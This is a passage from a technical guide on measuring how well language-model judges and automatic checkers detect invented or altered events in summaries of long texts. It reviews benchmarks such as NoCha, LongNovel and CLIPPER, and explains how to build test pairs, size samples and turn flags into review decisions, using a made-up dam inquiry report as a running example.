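Part of that gap may come from the instructions. More importantly, the program started from the relevant passage, and nobody who checks S3 has such a passage. The method also counts a sentence as a hallucination if its support is on another page. The 91.6 per cent is therefore best read as the result when the search is perfect and one passage can settle the question. Even under those conditions, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored only 64.3 per cent.

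### True and false versions of the same event

Another way to stop a judge from scoring well by approving everything is to pair each true statement with a false one. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, a test set of 1,001 such pairs written by 23 readers about 67 books. The books averaged 127,000 tokens, and all but four were from 2023 or 2024. The judge receives the whole book and one statement at a time, and it scores on a pair only if it accepts the true statement and rejects the false one. Random answers would score 25 per cent, and a judge that always answered "true" would score zero.

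An example on the NoCha website pairs two statements about a fantasy novel. In the first, a character cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and in the second she can. The first is true, because the supposed key turns out to be a cure for a poison. A judge that looked only for scenes with the character and the key could easily make a mistake.

GPT-4o did best, judging 55.8 per cent of pairs correctly. Claude 3 Opus reached 49.4 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1 and GPT-4 Turbo 40.2. Every open-weight model did worse than random answers, and the best of them scored 22.5 per cent. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current judge would do.

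Karpinska and colleagues compare the models' scores on pairs of statements with a human score of 97.4 per cent on single statements. The human score comes from new readers of six of the books, who agreed with 148 of 152 labels. If their mistakes were independent, these readers would get about 95 per cent of pairs right. On the same assumption, GPT-4o, which got 55.8 per cent of pairs right, would get about 75 per cent of single statements right, still far below the human score.

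The set also allows a direct comparison between searching a book and reading it. On the pairs that both versions could attempt, GPT-4o scored 58.2 per cent with the whole book. With passages of about 285 words from a keyword search, it scored as follows:

| Evidence for GPT-4o | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| 5 passages | 28.9% |
| 25 passages | 46.5% |
| 50 passages | 51.0% |
| Whole book | 58.2% |

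Judges given five passages, a common setting in automatic checkers, did barely better than guessing, probably because the evidence is spread so widely. Readers examined 121 pairs and found that one or two sentences could settle only 12.4 per cent of them, while 39.7 per cent needed a longer continuous passage and 47.9 per cent needed the whole book. The commercial models averaged 59.8 per cent on the pairs that a sentence or two could settle and 41.6 per cent on those that needed the whole book.

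Companies often advertise how well their models handle long inputs with "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a model has to find one sentence hidden in a long text. GPT-4 Turbo had a perfect score on the simplest of these tests at 128,000 tokens, but such a score doesn't guarantee that a model can check a summary. Models also often gave inaccurate explanations for correct verdicts, so a correct verdict was not always a sign of understanding.

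NoCha is a limited test of whether judges can detect invented events. Each false statement is paired with a true one about the same event, so the book always contains the real version, and the judge can reject the false statement by finding it. This makes the task closer to S4 than to S3.

### A test set with four source lengths

The most recent of these tests, *LongNovel*, appeared in August 2026. It covers sources of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens, so it can show whether judges get worse as the text grows. Its developers needed faithful and unfaithful summaries at every length, and getting people to read whole novels for this purpose would have been too expensive. They worked upwards from chapters instead:

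1. Sixteen annotators summarised the chapters of 29 Chinese novels, with one person drafting each summary and two others revising it. For English, the developers took chapters with existing human summaries from an older collection, BookSum.
2. A program joined neighbouring chapters until they reached the target length, and joined their summaries.
3. Gemini 3 Pro condensed the joined summaries to between 900 and 1,500 words, depending on the length of the source. These became faithful examples.
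4. For unfaithful examples, other models rewrote human summaries to include errors of chosen types.
5. For more natural examples, GPT-4o and two smaller models wrote summaries of their own. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored them, and Gemini 3 Flash made the final decision.

Half of the 600 test summaries are unfaithful. The set has 212 summaries from the third step, 156 from the fourth and 232 from the fifth. It has 200 at each of the two shorter lengths and 100 at each of the two longer ones.

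A judge reads the source and the whole summary, then scores the summary from 0 to 5. Scores of 0 to 2 count as "unfaithful" and 3 to 5 as "faithful". A judge could therefore detect an invented meeting and deduct a point or two, and the summary would still count as "faithful".

The reference labels for 232 of the summaries come from three language models, so a judge that repeats their mistakes is marked correct. Two people validated only 204 of the 600 summaries, comparing each unfaithful one with a faithful counterpart. The English sources include *Sense and Sensibility* and *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*, so some judges may have answered from memory.

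### Does accuracy fall as the source gets longer?

These are the balanced accuracies for judges that received the source first and the summary after it, without further instructions to reason step by step:

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
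| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.775 | 0.735 | 0.640 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.420 | 0.310 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

*LongNovel* describes a downward trend for both commercial and open models, but the table supports that for only some of them. DeepSeek-v4-flash did slightly better at 100,000 tokens than at 16,000, GPT-5.2 had its best result at 64,000, and Qwen3-32B was equally weak at every length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost nine points between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and little after that.

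The four source lengths also differ in other ways. The condensed summaries for the longest sources have about 1,500 words instead of 900, so the judge has more to check. Planted errors account for 61 of the 100 unfaithful summaries at 32,000 tokens and 20 of the 50 at 100,000. Any of these differences may contribute to a drop between two columns.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.000 because it stopped giving verdicts, not because it got every verdict backwards. It repeated itself or wrote a new summary of the novel instead of checking the one it was given, and the developers counted every such output as wrong. Something similar probably happened to MiniCheck, which got 62 per cent of the faithful summaries right at 100,000 tokens and none of the unfaithful ones. MiniCheck's developers designed it to compare a single claim with a short document, so its score of 0.31 shows that it is the wrong tool for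 checking a whole summary against a whole novel, not that its verdicts are worse than chance. A program that uses any judge should detect such failed outputs and try again, since they are not evidence about the summary.

With only 100 summaries at the greatest length, chance also plays a large part. The 95 per cent intervals below show how far the scores might move with another sample of the same size:

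| Judge at 100,000 tokens | Balanced accuracy | 95% interval | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.83 | 0.75–0.90 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 0.65–0.82 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.68 | 0.61–0.75 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.58–0.76 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.67 | 0.60–0.74 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

DeepSeek-v4-flash leads GPT-5.2 by nine summaries, and their intervals overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3 have the same balanced accuracy but would suit quite different purposes. DeepSeek-v3 hardly ever flagged a faithful summary, but it missed almost two thirds of the unfaithful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught about two thirds of the unfaithful summaries but wrongly flagged a third of the faithful ones.

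Even a score of 0.83 would be of limited use for real book summaries, because the judge gives one verdict for the whole summary. If nearly every summary contains some error, as Kim and colleagues found with 2024 models, a reviewer learns almost nothing from a correct verdict of "unfaithful".

Length may matter less than the number of passages a judge has to connect. *NovelHopQA* (2025) tested models with questions about novels that took one to four steps of reasoning to answer. On one-step questions, most models' scores fell by about four to six points when the text grew from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, scores averaged about twelve points lower on four-step questions than on one-step questions. The models were answering questions rather than verifying statements, but the pattern matches NoCha, where models had the most trouble with spread-out evidence. A judge might therefore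 be able to check S1 against a 200,000-token dam report but have much more trouble with a statement that depends on three chapters.

### Prompts, voting, retrieval and training

*LongNovel* also covers several ways of improving a judge. The table shows what three of them did to balanced accuracy at 100,000 tokens:

| Method | DeepSeek-v3 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary after the source | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
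| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Summary before the source | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Retrieval, with the full text as a fallback | 0.50 | 0.75 | Not tested |

Step-by-step reasoning appears to help Claude, although it made almost no difference at 64,000 tokens. It lowered DeepSeek-v3's accuracy at all four lengths, which is less likely to be due to chance. There is no general rule, so anyone setting up a judge has to test their model with and without step-by-step reasoning.

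There is clearer evidence for putting the summary after the book. At 100,000 tokens, all the commercial models with results for both orders did worse when the summary came first, and Claude fell to the level of guessing. In that order, the summary is 100,000 tokens back by the time the model reaches the end of the novel. Two small Qwen models did better with the summary first, but they were close to guessing either way. For the dam report, the statement and the instructions should come after the 300 pages.

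The retrieval method combines a narrow search with a full reading. A program cuts the summary into pieces of about a sentence and matches each piece to a stretch of the novel, moving forward through the book as the summary does. The judge scores the piece against that stretch. If the score is 2 or lower, the judge scores the piece again against the entire text, and the program flags the summary only if the second score is also low.

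When DeepSeek-v3 judged summaries piece by piece, it flagged 92 per cent of the faithful ones, because a single rejected piece is enough to flag a whole summary. If a summary has 75 sentences and the judge's mistakes are independent, wrongly rejecting just 3.3 per cent of sound sentences would produce that rate. GPT-5.2 flagged 32 per cent of faithful summaries with the same method, which would require wrongly rejecting only about 0.5 per cent of sound sentences. Small differences in accuracy on single statements therefore lead to very large differences on whole summaries.

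The fallback rechecks true statements whose evidence lies outside the matched stretch, but not false statements that the stretch seems to support. The saving is also limited because the stretches are long. At the greatest length, each call still used about 59,000 tokens, and a summary needs many calls.

Taking a majority vote among several models did not measurably improve results. A panel of DeepSeek-v4-flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.82 at 100,000 tokens, against 0.83 for DeepSeek-v4-flash alone. A panel of DeepSeek-v3, DeepSeek-r1 and Claude missed 62 per cent of the unfaithful summaries, because the two DeepSeek models rarely flagged a summary as unfaithful and outvoted Claude.

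Training made the largest difference. Training Qwen3-8B on 5,354 examples with sources of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens raised its balanced accuracy at 100,000 tokens from 0.48 to 0.76, higher than that of GPT-5.2. The trained model had a recall of 0.54 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02. Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.72. The improvement carried over to texts about three times as long as any in training.

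Part of the trained model's success may come from recognising how a summary was produced instead of checking it against the novel, because the training and test examples were produced in the same way. For example, all the summaries that Gemini 3 Pro condensed from human ones were faithful, while 144 of the 232 that GPT-4o and the two smaller models wrote for the test were not. At 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B improved only from 0.568 to 0.577 when it trained on the natural examples alone, but reached 0.773 when the planted errors were included, possibly because it learned what planted errors look like. Running the trained model on the summaries without the novels would show how much of its success depends on reading them.

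### Which errors judges find

*LongNovel* divides errors into eight types. Here they are with made-up examples from the dam summary:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Entity | Adeyemi ordered the evacuation (S4) |
| Number | The flood destroyed 900 homes, where the report has 90 |
| Relation | Adeyemi and Price were cousins |
| Logical inversion | Adeyemi did not warn of the danger |
| Event hallucination | Price cancelled the evacuation |
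| Time | Price ordered the evacuation before Adeyemi's warning |
| Cause | Price resigned because of the letter, where the report gives illness as the reason |
| Event fabrication | Adeyemi and Price met on 8 March (S3) |

Wrong numbers and altered events were the easiest to find. GPT-5.2 identified 83 per cent of the wrong numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 79 per cent of the altered events. Errors of time and cause were the hardest, probably because everything in such a statement appears in the source and only the order or causal link is wrong. GPT-5.2 found only 36 per cent of the errors of time. Fabricated events belong to neither group, so recall for them presumably lies in between.

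These figures are stricter than the accuracies above because a judge gets credit for an error only if its written reasons point to that error. For the accuracies, finding any one error in a summary can be enough for a correct verdict. If the dam summary contained both a wrong number of homes and the meeting on 8 March, a judge that noticed only the number could call the summary unfaithful and be marked correct. A reviewer who then corrected only the number would still publish the accusation against Adeyemi and Price.

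A judge can accept a false detail that combines a character and a number from the source. In one of the failures, the source was a historical novel in which an emperor leads 40,000 soldiers against a rebellious prince, after another commander has left for a different war with 70,000. The summary gave the emperor's army as 70,000, but DeepSeek-v4-flash scored the summary five out of five and said it contained no hallucinations. The novel was one of the shortest sources in the test, at about 16,000 tokens.

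Judges also flagged faithful sentences as errors. Some objected because the wording differed from the novel's or a minor detail was missing, and some proposed a "correction" identical to the original sentence. A program can discard the identical corrections, but someone has to check the other objections against the book to find out that they are wrong.

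## Testing a checker before relying on it

Published scores come mostly from news articles, scientific papers and novels, and a checker that does well on one kind of text can do badly on another. Anyone checking summaries of inquiry reports should therefore test the checker on inquiry reports, by giving it statements that people have already verified and counting its mistakes.

### Building the test

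The test takes five steps:

1. Choose several sources of the same kind and length as those in the real work. They should be unpublished or newer than the checker's training data, because a checker may judge a well-known text from memory.
2. Write statements that each source supports, and note the supporting pages. Cover all parts of the source, and include some statements that depend on several pages.
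3. Give each supported statement a false twin with the same structure and about the same length, but with a planted error.
4. Run the checker on all the statements in random order, with the same prompt, search and threshold as in the real work.
5. Calculate recall for each type of error and the false-alarm rate for supported statements, separately for each source length.

For the dam report, the pairs might look like this:

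| Type of error | Supported statement | False twin |
|---|---|---|
| Invented person | Police set up a roadblock in another town | Inspector Clara Moss set up a roadblock in another town |
| Invented event | Adeyemi and Price met on 14 January to discuss the spillway | Adeyemi and Price met on 8 March to discuss the evacuation |
| Swapped roles | Price ordered the evacuation | Adeyemi ordered the evacuation |

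A checker that mainly detects contradictions could catch every swapped role and miss every invented event, and a single recall figure wouldn't show this. Invented events also take the most work to write, because someone has to confirm that the report doesn't record them, which means checking at least every page that mentions both people.

To measure the effect of length, the same pairs can be run against the relevant chapter, then a third of the report, then the whole report. Only the amount of surrounding text then changes. Length can matter well before 300 pages. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested checkers on answers to questions about supplied texts. A language-model judge had an F1 of 0.71 when the text was under 1,000 characters and 0.62 when it was over 5,000, which is still less than two pages. A small model trained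 for the task fell from 0.73 to 0.50. (Different shares of errors in the groups may explain part of the drop.)

If the checker judges whole summaries, each planted error has to go into an otherwise faithful summary. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) adjusted the surrounding sentences when they planted errors, so that the summaries did not contradict themselves. Otherwise, a checker could find the error without checking the source.

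### How CLIPPER writes true and false pairs

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is expensive. In *CLIPPER*, Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) had language models write 19,000 statements about 479 out-of-copyright novels averaging 90,000 tokens. They first gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a whole novel and asked for pairs. Only 27 per cent of the 52 statements they checked by hand had no faults. Some "false" statements were true, others repeated earlier ones, and many had explanations that cited the wrong chapters.

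CLIPPER avoids much of this by compressing the book first:

1. Claude outlines each chapter separately, with a one-sentence synopsis, up to seven major events and a list of characters. Together, the outlines are about a tenth as long as the book.
2. GPT-4o writes a short summary of the whole book, which helps keep the statements consistent with the rest of the story.
3. Claude picks two or three related events, from one chapter or several, and combines them in a true one-sentence statement without quotations or chapter numbers.
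4. Claude writes a false version that changes one detail or one relationship and keeps the length and structure.
5. A model removes duplicates, and GPT-4o checks the statements against the outlines.

In one pair of statements, masked rustlers steal a herd of cattle, which later turns up with General Pasquale in the true version and with a man called Harrison in the false one. With this method, 83 per cent of 66 checked statements had no faults, at about five cents each. Another 9 per cent were still wrong about the book or belonged to a faulty pair. Such errors can distort measured recall. If 9 of 100 planted errors are actually true, a perfect checker will appear to miss 9 per cent of them, so a person has to check every pair against the source.

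Pham and colleagues also ran a control that every test of this kind should include. They gave models the statements without the books, to see whether they could identify the false ones from the wording alone. No model did noticeably better than guessing, even after training on thousands of such pairs.

CLIPPER's pairs are easier than those that readers write. After training on them, Llama 3.1 8B judged 76 per cent of new CLIPPER pairs correctly, up from 28 per cent, but only 32 per cent of NoCha's reader-written pairs, up from 17 per cent. Pham and colleagues suggest that readers ask about small details that an outline leaves out. A more important limit for finding fabrications is that CLIPPER's false statements alter events that are in the book, so most of them resemble S4. To get more statements like S3, a tester could ask the model for a plausible event that would fit between two entries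 in the outline, then have a person confirm that the source has no such event.

### How many statements are enough

Suppose the checker finds 40 of 50 planted errors, a recall of 80 per cent. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in that figure:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share found, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p at 0.80, the results are:

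| Errors found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49–94% |
| 40 of 50 | 67–89% |
| 160 of 200 | 74–85% |

Fifty errors are enough to identify a bad checker, but too few to choose between two good ones or to divide among three types of error. If a checker found 14 of 17 invented events, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate would be 59 to 94 per cent. Fifty errors of each type is a more reasonable minimum, and the same 150 pairs can be used at every source length.

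Measuring the false alarm rate takes a larger sample because supported statements are much more common in real summaries. If a checker raises no false alarms on 50 supported statements, its true rate could still be about 6 per cent. Among 1,000 statements of which 980 are supported, a 6 per cent rate would produce about 59 false alarms. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 supported statements with no false alarms, so the test needs many supported statements that aren't paired with a false version.

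Two checkers should judge the same statements, so that they can be compared on the ones where they disagree. If one checker finds eight errors that the other misses, and misses three that the other finds, two equally good checkers would split at least this unevenly about 23 per cent of the time. All these calculations assume that the statements are independent, but statements about the same report share its vocabulary and layout, so 50 statements from five reports are better evidence than 50 from one.

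### Errors that models make on their own

A checker can learn to recognise planted errors without becoming good at finding real ones. Chen and colleagues compared checkers on HaluEval, in which GPT-3.5 had written false answers on request, and on three collections of errors that models had made unprompted. Errors were rarer in the unprompted collections, so balanced accuracy, worked out here from their figures for recall, precision and accuracy, gives a fairer comparison than the F1 they report:

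| Collection | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Mistral 7B, trained on the same collection |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (planted errors) | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| RAGTruth (unprompted) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| TRIVIA+ (unprompted) | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Dolly (unprompted) | 0.69 | Not tested |

The judge, which had no special training, did about as well on one of the unprompted collections as on the planted errors. The trained model was almost perfect on planted errors but much worse on the other collections. Testing on planted errors therefore seems most misleading when the checker was trained on similar errors. The collections differ in other ways, so the comparison is only rough.

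Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, studied unprompted errors in summaries of longer documents. The older summaries in their study came from models that predate ChatGPT, such as BART. The newer set included some of those models but also GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. The table combines their counts for two checkers, AlignScore and FineSurE, which prompts a language model to judge each sentence and name the type of error:

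| | AlignScore, older | FineSurE, older | AlignScore, newer | FineSurE, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, all errors | 78% | 90% | 39% | 73% |
| Recall, content not in the source | 98% | 94% | 42% | 65% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 36% | 15% | 17% |
| Flags that were right | 18% | 22% | 17% | 25% |

FineSurE found almost all the unsupported content in the older summaries but only about two thirds of it in the newer ones. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because unverifiable interpretation, such as a sentence about the themes a story explores, also counts as unsupported content in the newer set. False alarms were a problem in both sets. Only 392 of the 5,299 sentences in the newer summaries contained an error, but FineSurE flagged 1,129.

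The errors that checkers missed were often small changes of role. A GPT-3.5 summary of a science fiction story made Starrett Blade a space pirate, when he hunts pirates, and only two of the checkers noticed. Zhong and Litman found that GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.02 with human scores on summaries by commercial models, compared with 0.54 on summaries by pre-ChatGPT models. The low figure may partly reflect how few errors the commercial models made, since a correlation is hard to measure when few summaries are bad.

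To collect hard cases for *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) ran five checkers on summaries by ten models and kept passages for which the checkers disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed unsuitable passages, people labelled the remaining 660 summaries. The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58 per cent, compared with 56 for GPT-4o and 55 for the best version of MiniCheck.

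These scores do not predict how a checker will do on ordinary summaries. The cases were ones on which five checkers disagreed, so some of the five had to be wrong each time, which pushes their scores towards 50 per cent. But MiniCheck was not one of the five and still did badly, which suggests that the cases are difficult. Most passages had fewer than 400 words, so length cannot explain the difficulty. The checkers are also old now.

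A good test therefore includes real summaries from the model that will do the summarising. People can label all the statements the checker flags and a random sample of the rest. Errors in real summaries are rare, so labelling every statement is wasteful, but labelling only the flagged ones gives no information about recall. Suppose a checker flags 100 of 1,000 statements and people confirm 15 errors. They then read 200 of the 900 that passed and find two more errors, which suggests about nine missed errors in total and a recall of 15 out of 24, or 63 per cent. Because the sample contained only two missed errors, the true recall could be anywhere from about 32 to 86 per cent. Planted errors are still useful because they give a much more precise figure for the same effort.

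### What human labels miss

The labels in such a test come from people, who also make mistakes. Krishna and colleagues found that 73 per cent of 162 papers on long summaries included no human evaluation of them at all. They tested three ways to make such evaluation more reliable, using 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers:

- **Judge short units.** Annotators who gave each story summary one overall score differed by an average standard deviation of 18.5 points out of 100. When they judged each clause and the researchers averaged the results, this fell to 6.8.
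- **Label a random part if necessary.** Labelling half the units in each summary preserved most of the ranking, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of up to 0.89 with full labelling. The full range was 0.78 to 0.89, and annotators' scores varied 30 to 40 per cent more.
- **Read the whole source.** Highlighting passages that seemed relevant did not make annotators more accurate at finding planted errors (92 per cent, against 93 without highlights). They found highlights least useful for unsupported statements, because they still had to search the rest of the text.

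Labelling half the units works for comparing summarisers that make many errors, but it is risky when a summary contains a single invented meeting, because the meeting has an even chance of falling in the half that an annotator skips. Krishna and colleagues gave each annotator a different random half, so with three annotators the chance that nobody reads the meeting falls to one in eight.

Even careful labels of every sentence can be incomplete. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, compared three procedures on 96 summaries of amateur short stories, which averaged only 767 words. In one, three freelancers judged every sentence. In another, three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed their disagreements. In the last, GPT-4 suggested possible errors and three other freelancers decided whether they were real. The researchers then merged the results, after removing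 false errors from the GPT-4 procedure:

| Procedure | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 | Faithful summaries wrongly flagged, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 | 0 |
| Freelancers, with suggestions from GPT-4 | 50 | 15 |

The two zeros follow from the method, because the merged labels include every error that those two procedures found. The freelancers who judged sentences agreed almost perfectly with one another and still missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, so agreement between annotators is weak evidence that they have found every error. One error that only the GPT-4 procedure caught was a swapped role. In the summary, a man rejects a woman and calls her a "Karen", but in the story his husband says it.

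The results also depend on who labels the summaries. When Subbiah and colleagues asked for a single verdict on each summary, workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk passed 97 per cent, freelancers from Upwork passed 64 per cent and the researchers passed 45 per cent.

Incomplete labels can make a checker look as good as an expert. The best automatic checker had a balanced accuracy of 67 per cent against the freelancers' sentence labels, and the researchers had 69. Against the merged labels, the checker scored 65 and the researchers 86. The merged labels included the researchers' own, so 86 overstates their accuracy, but the near-tie on the freelancers' labels was clearly misleading.

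### Passing a summary that is mostly right

A summary is usually defined as unfaithful if it contains even one unsupported sentence. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines whether people apply this rule or accept summaries that are mostly correct. The study used four collections that labeled each summary as a whole but not its individual sentences, so five open-weight language models judged the sentences.

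The researchers then calculated two scores for each summary. The *minimum* is 1 if every sentence passes and 0 otherwise, while the *mean* is the share of sentences that pass. If people apply the strict rule, their labels should follow the minimum more closely than the mean. The judges' mistakes could distort this comparison, because one wrong flag can change the minimum from 1 to 0. The researchers therefore calculated how many mistakes the method could tolerate and estimated from hand-labelled sentences that all five judges were below that limit.

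They also reviewed some of the summaries that had passed even though all five judges had flagged a sentence:

| Collection | Judges for which the mean fitted better | Passed summaries with a sentence flagged by all five | Reviewed sentences that were really unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
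| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The review is good evidence that some summaries labeled "faithful" contain real errors, although the reviewers were the researchers themselves and the samples were small. It is weaker evidence that people label a summary by their overall impression of it. HaluEval's labels don't reflect anyone's impression, because they record only whether a summary was the original reference or a deliberately false version. For the papers and government reports in DiverSumm, Zhong and Litman explain that the labels were produced by automatically applying the strict rule to human verdicts on each sentence. The people who gave those verdicts must therefore have missed the errors even though they were reading sentence by sentence.

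A follow-up in the same study is a cleaner test because people had judged its sentences directly. A model split each sentence into about five smaller claims, and the five judges checked each one. The mean fitted the human verdicts better than the minimum did in all ten comparisons. The researchers then reviewed 20 sentences that people had passed but in which all five judges had rejected a claim, and confirmed nine errors. One sentence described a vote as unanimous when the source recorded only that the ayes had it. People do seem to let a small error through when everything else is right, even within a single sentence.

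### How wrong labels change a ranking

Researchers usually rank checkers by how well they agree with human labels, which can favor a worse checker when the labelers miss errors. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries contain one invented event each, and the labelers notice only eight. A strict checker flags all 20, a lenient one flags only those eight, and neither flags any of the other 80. The lenient checker ranks higher because it matches every label, while the strict one disagrees with the labels on the 12 summaries whose invented events the labelers missed.

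| | Balanced accuracy against the labels | True balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict checker | 93% | 100% |
| Lenient checker | 100% | 70% |

The wrong checker ranks first when scored against these labels, and the 12 additional errors that the strict checker found count as false alarms. Tuning the checker to these labels would train it to ignore the same errors that people overlook.

Labels written by a language model can distort a ranking even more. Chen and colleagues collected up to six human labels per item for TRIVIA+, because a single annotator was right only about 77 per cent of the time. They then scored the same checkers against the final human labels and against labels from a commercial language model, which were 75 per cent accurate:

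| Checker | F1, human labels | F1, model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with three examples in its prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Judge with an automatically improved prompt | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Small trained model | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The four checkers were nearly tied when scored against the human labels, but the two judges were far ahead when scored against the model's labels, probably because those labels came from the same model the judges use. The paper does not name the labelling model, but its accuracy exactly matches the plain judge's, and the table has no score for the plain judge on these labels. If the models are the same, the 0.93 mostly measures how often a model's judgments match its own labels. A model that labels test data should therefore come from a different company than any of the checkers in the test.

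Errors in human labels had less effect. When Chen and colleagues replaced 15 per cent of the final labels with ones from annotators who had disagreed, these checkers' F1 scores fell by 0.03 to 0.06 and their ranking changed slightly.

For the dam report, it makes sense to have two people label the statements independently, one going through the summary sentence by sentence and the other starting from a model's list of possible errors. Somebody should then reread the source wherever the checker disagrees with their labels, without knowing which verdict came from the checker. Otherwise, real errors that only the checker found would count as false alarms. Reviewing only the disagreements slightly favours the checker, because errors that both it and the people missed never come up, so the statements under review should also include a random sample of those on which they all agreed.

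## Turning verdicts into a decision and choosing what a person should read

A checker's recall and false-alarm rate determine how far a reader can trust its flags on real summaries. Suppose 40 summaries of long reports contain 25 statements each, and 20 of the 1,000 statements are invented. A checker with a recall of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent flags 16 of the invented statements and 49 of the 980 supported ones. Only about a quarter of its 65 flags are right, but a person can check 65 statements far more easily than 1,000.

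### Rejecting every flagged summary

The office might prefer to skip that work and reject any summary with a flag. But a summary of 25 supported statements has a 72 per cent chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.95²⁵). The table shows the results of this rule if the 20 inventions are in 20 different summaries and the checker's mistakes are independent:

| | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
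| Flagged statements | 65 | 26 |
| Flags that are right | 25% | 62% |
| Chance of a false flag on a clean summary | 72% | 22% |
| Clean summaries rejected, out of 20 | 14 | 4 |
| Summaries with an invention rejected, out of 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Summaries that pass | 7 | 19 |
| Share of passing summaries with an invention | 17% | 17% |

The share of passing summaries that contain an invention depends almost entirely on recall. A lower false-alarm rate saves ten good summaries from rejection but hardly changes that share. With a recall of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would fall to about 5 per cent. If the model instead rewrites each rejected summary until one passes, and the new summaries contain inventions as often as the old ones, 17 per cent of those that pass will still contain one.

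*HalluPeer* (2026) studied a similar task and found 20 hallucinations in 1,161 peer reviews of scientific papers. A model trained for the task flagged 272 reviews and caught all 20. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 and wrongly flagged about three reviews, a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent. An editor would have to read 272 reviews to find every known error, or about 20 to find most of them. With so few errors, the 95 per cent intervals for recall are wide (84 to 100 per cent for the trained model and 64 to 95 for Claude).

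### The average, the worst score and the number of flags

The average score of a summary's statements is useful for comparing summarisers, because a checker's random mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of summaries. The summariser with the higher average is probably more faithful. The average is a poor guide to a single summary, because one fabrication hardly lowers it.

The minimum, or worst score, matches the strict definition of faithfulness, but *Averaging Bias* notes that it is more sensitive to the checker's errors. It is therefore better for deciding what to read first than for rejecting summaries automatically.

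The number of flags can help the office decide whether to repair a summary or start again. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a clean summary of 25 statements gets 1.25 false flags on average, and fewer than 1 per cent of such summaries get five or more. Five flags therefore suggest that something went wrong with the whole summary, such as a model mixing up two chapters. Requiring several flags before anyone looks would be a mistake, because if the office ignored summaries with fewer than three, it would miss about 70 per cent of those with one invention. One flag is enough reason for a person to check S3.

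Repeated flags on the same point also carry some information. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed the points that a checker had flagged in answers from four versions of a system. Of the points flagged in all four versions, 56 per cent were real hallucinations, compared with 23 per cent of those flagged in two and 26 per cent of those flagged in only one. Even four flags left close to an even chance of a false alarm, so the number of flags is more useful for choosing what to review first than for deciding whether a point is a hallucination.

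### A sequence of checks for the dam report

Running the most thorough check on every statement is expensive, so it makes sense to start with cheaper ones. The danger is that a step which *clears* a statement removes it from all later checks. If an early step clears S3, nobody will look at it again. A step that only flags statements cannot do this kind of harm. The following sequence therefore limits what each step may clear:

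| Step | What it may do | What it passes on | Errors it can let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name search | Flag only | All statements, with missing names marked for a person | S3, S4 |
| Entailment model on retrieved passages | Flag contradictions, and clear a statement under strict conditions | Everything it does not clear | A wrong link between details in one passage |
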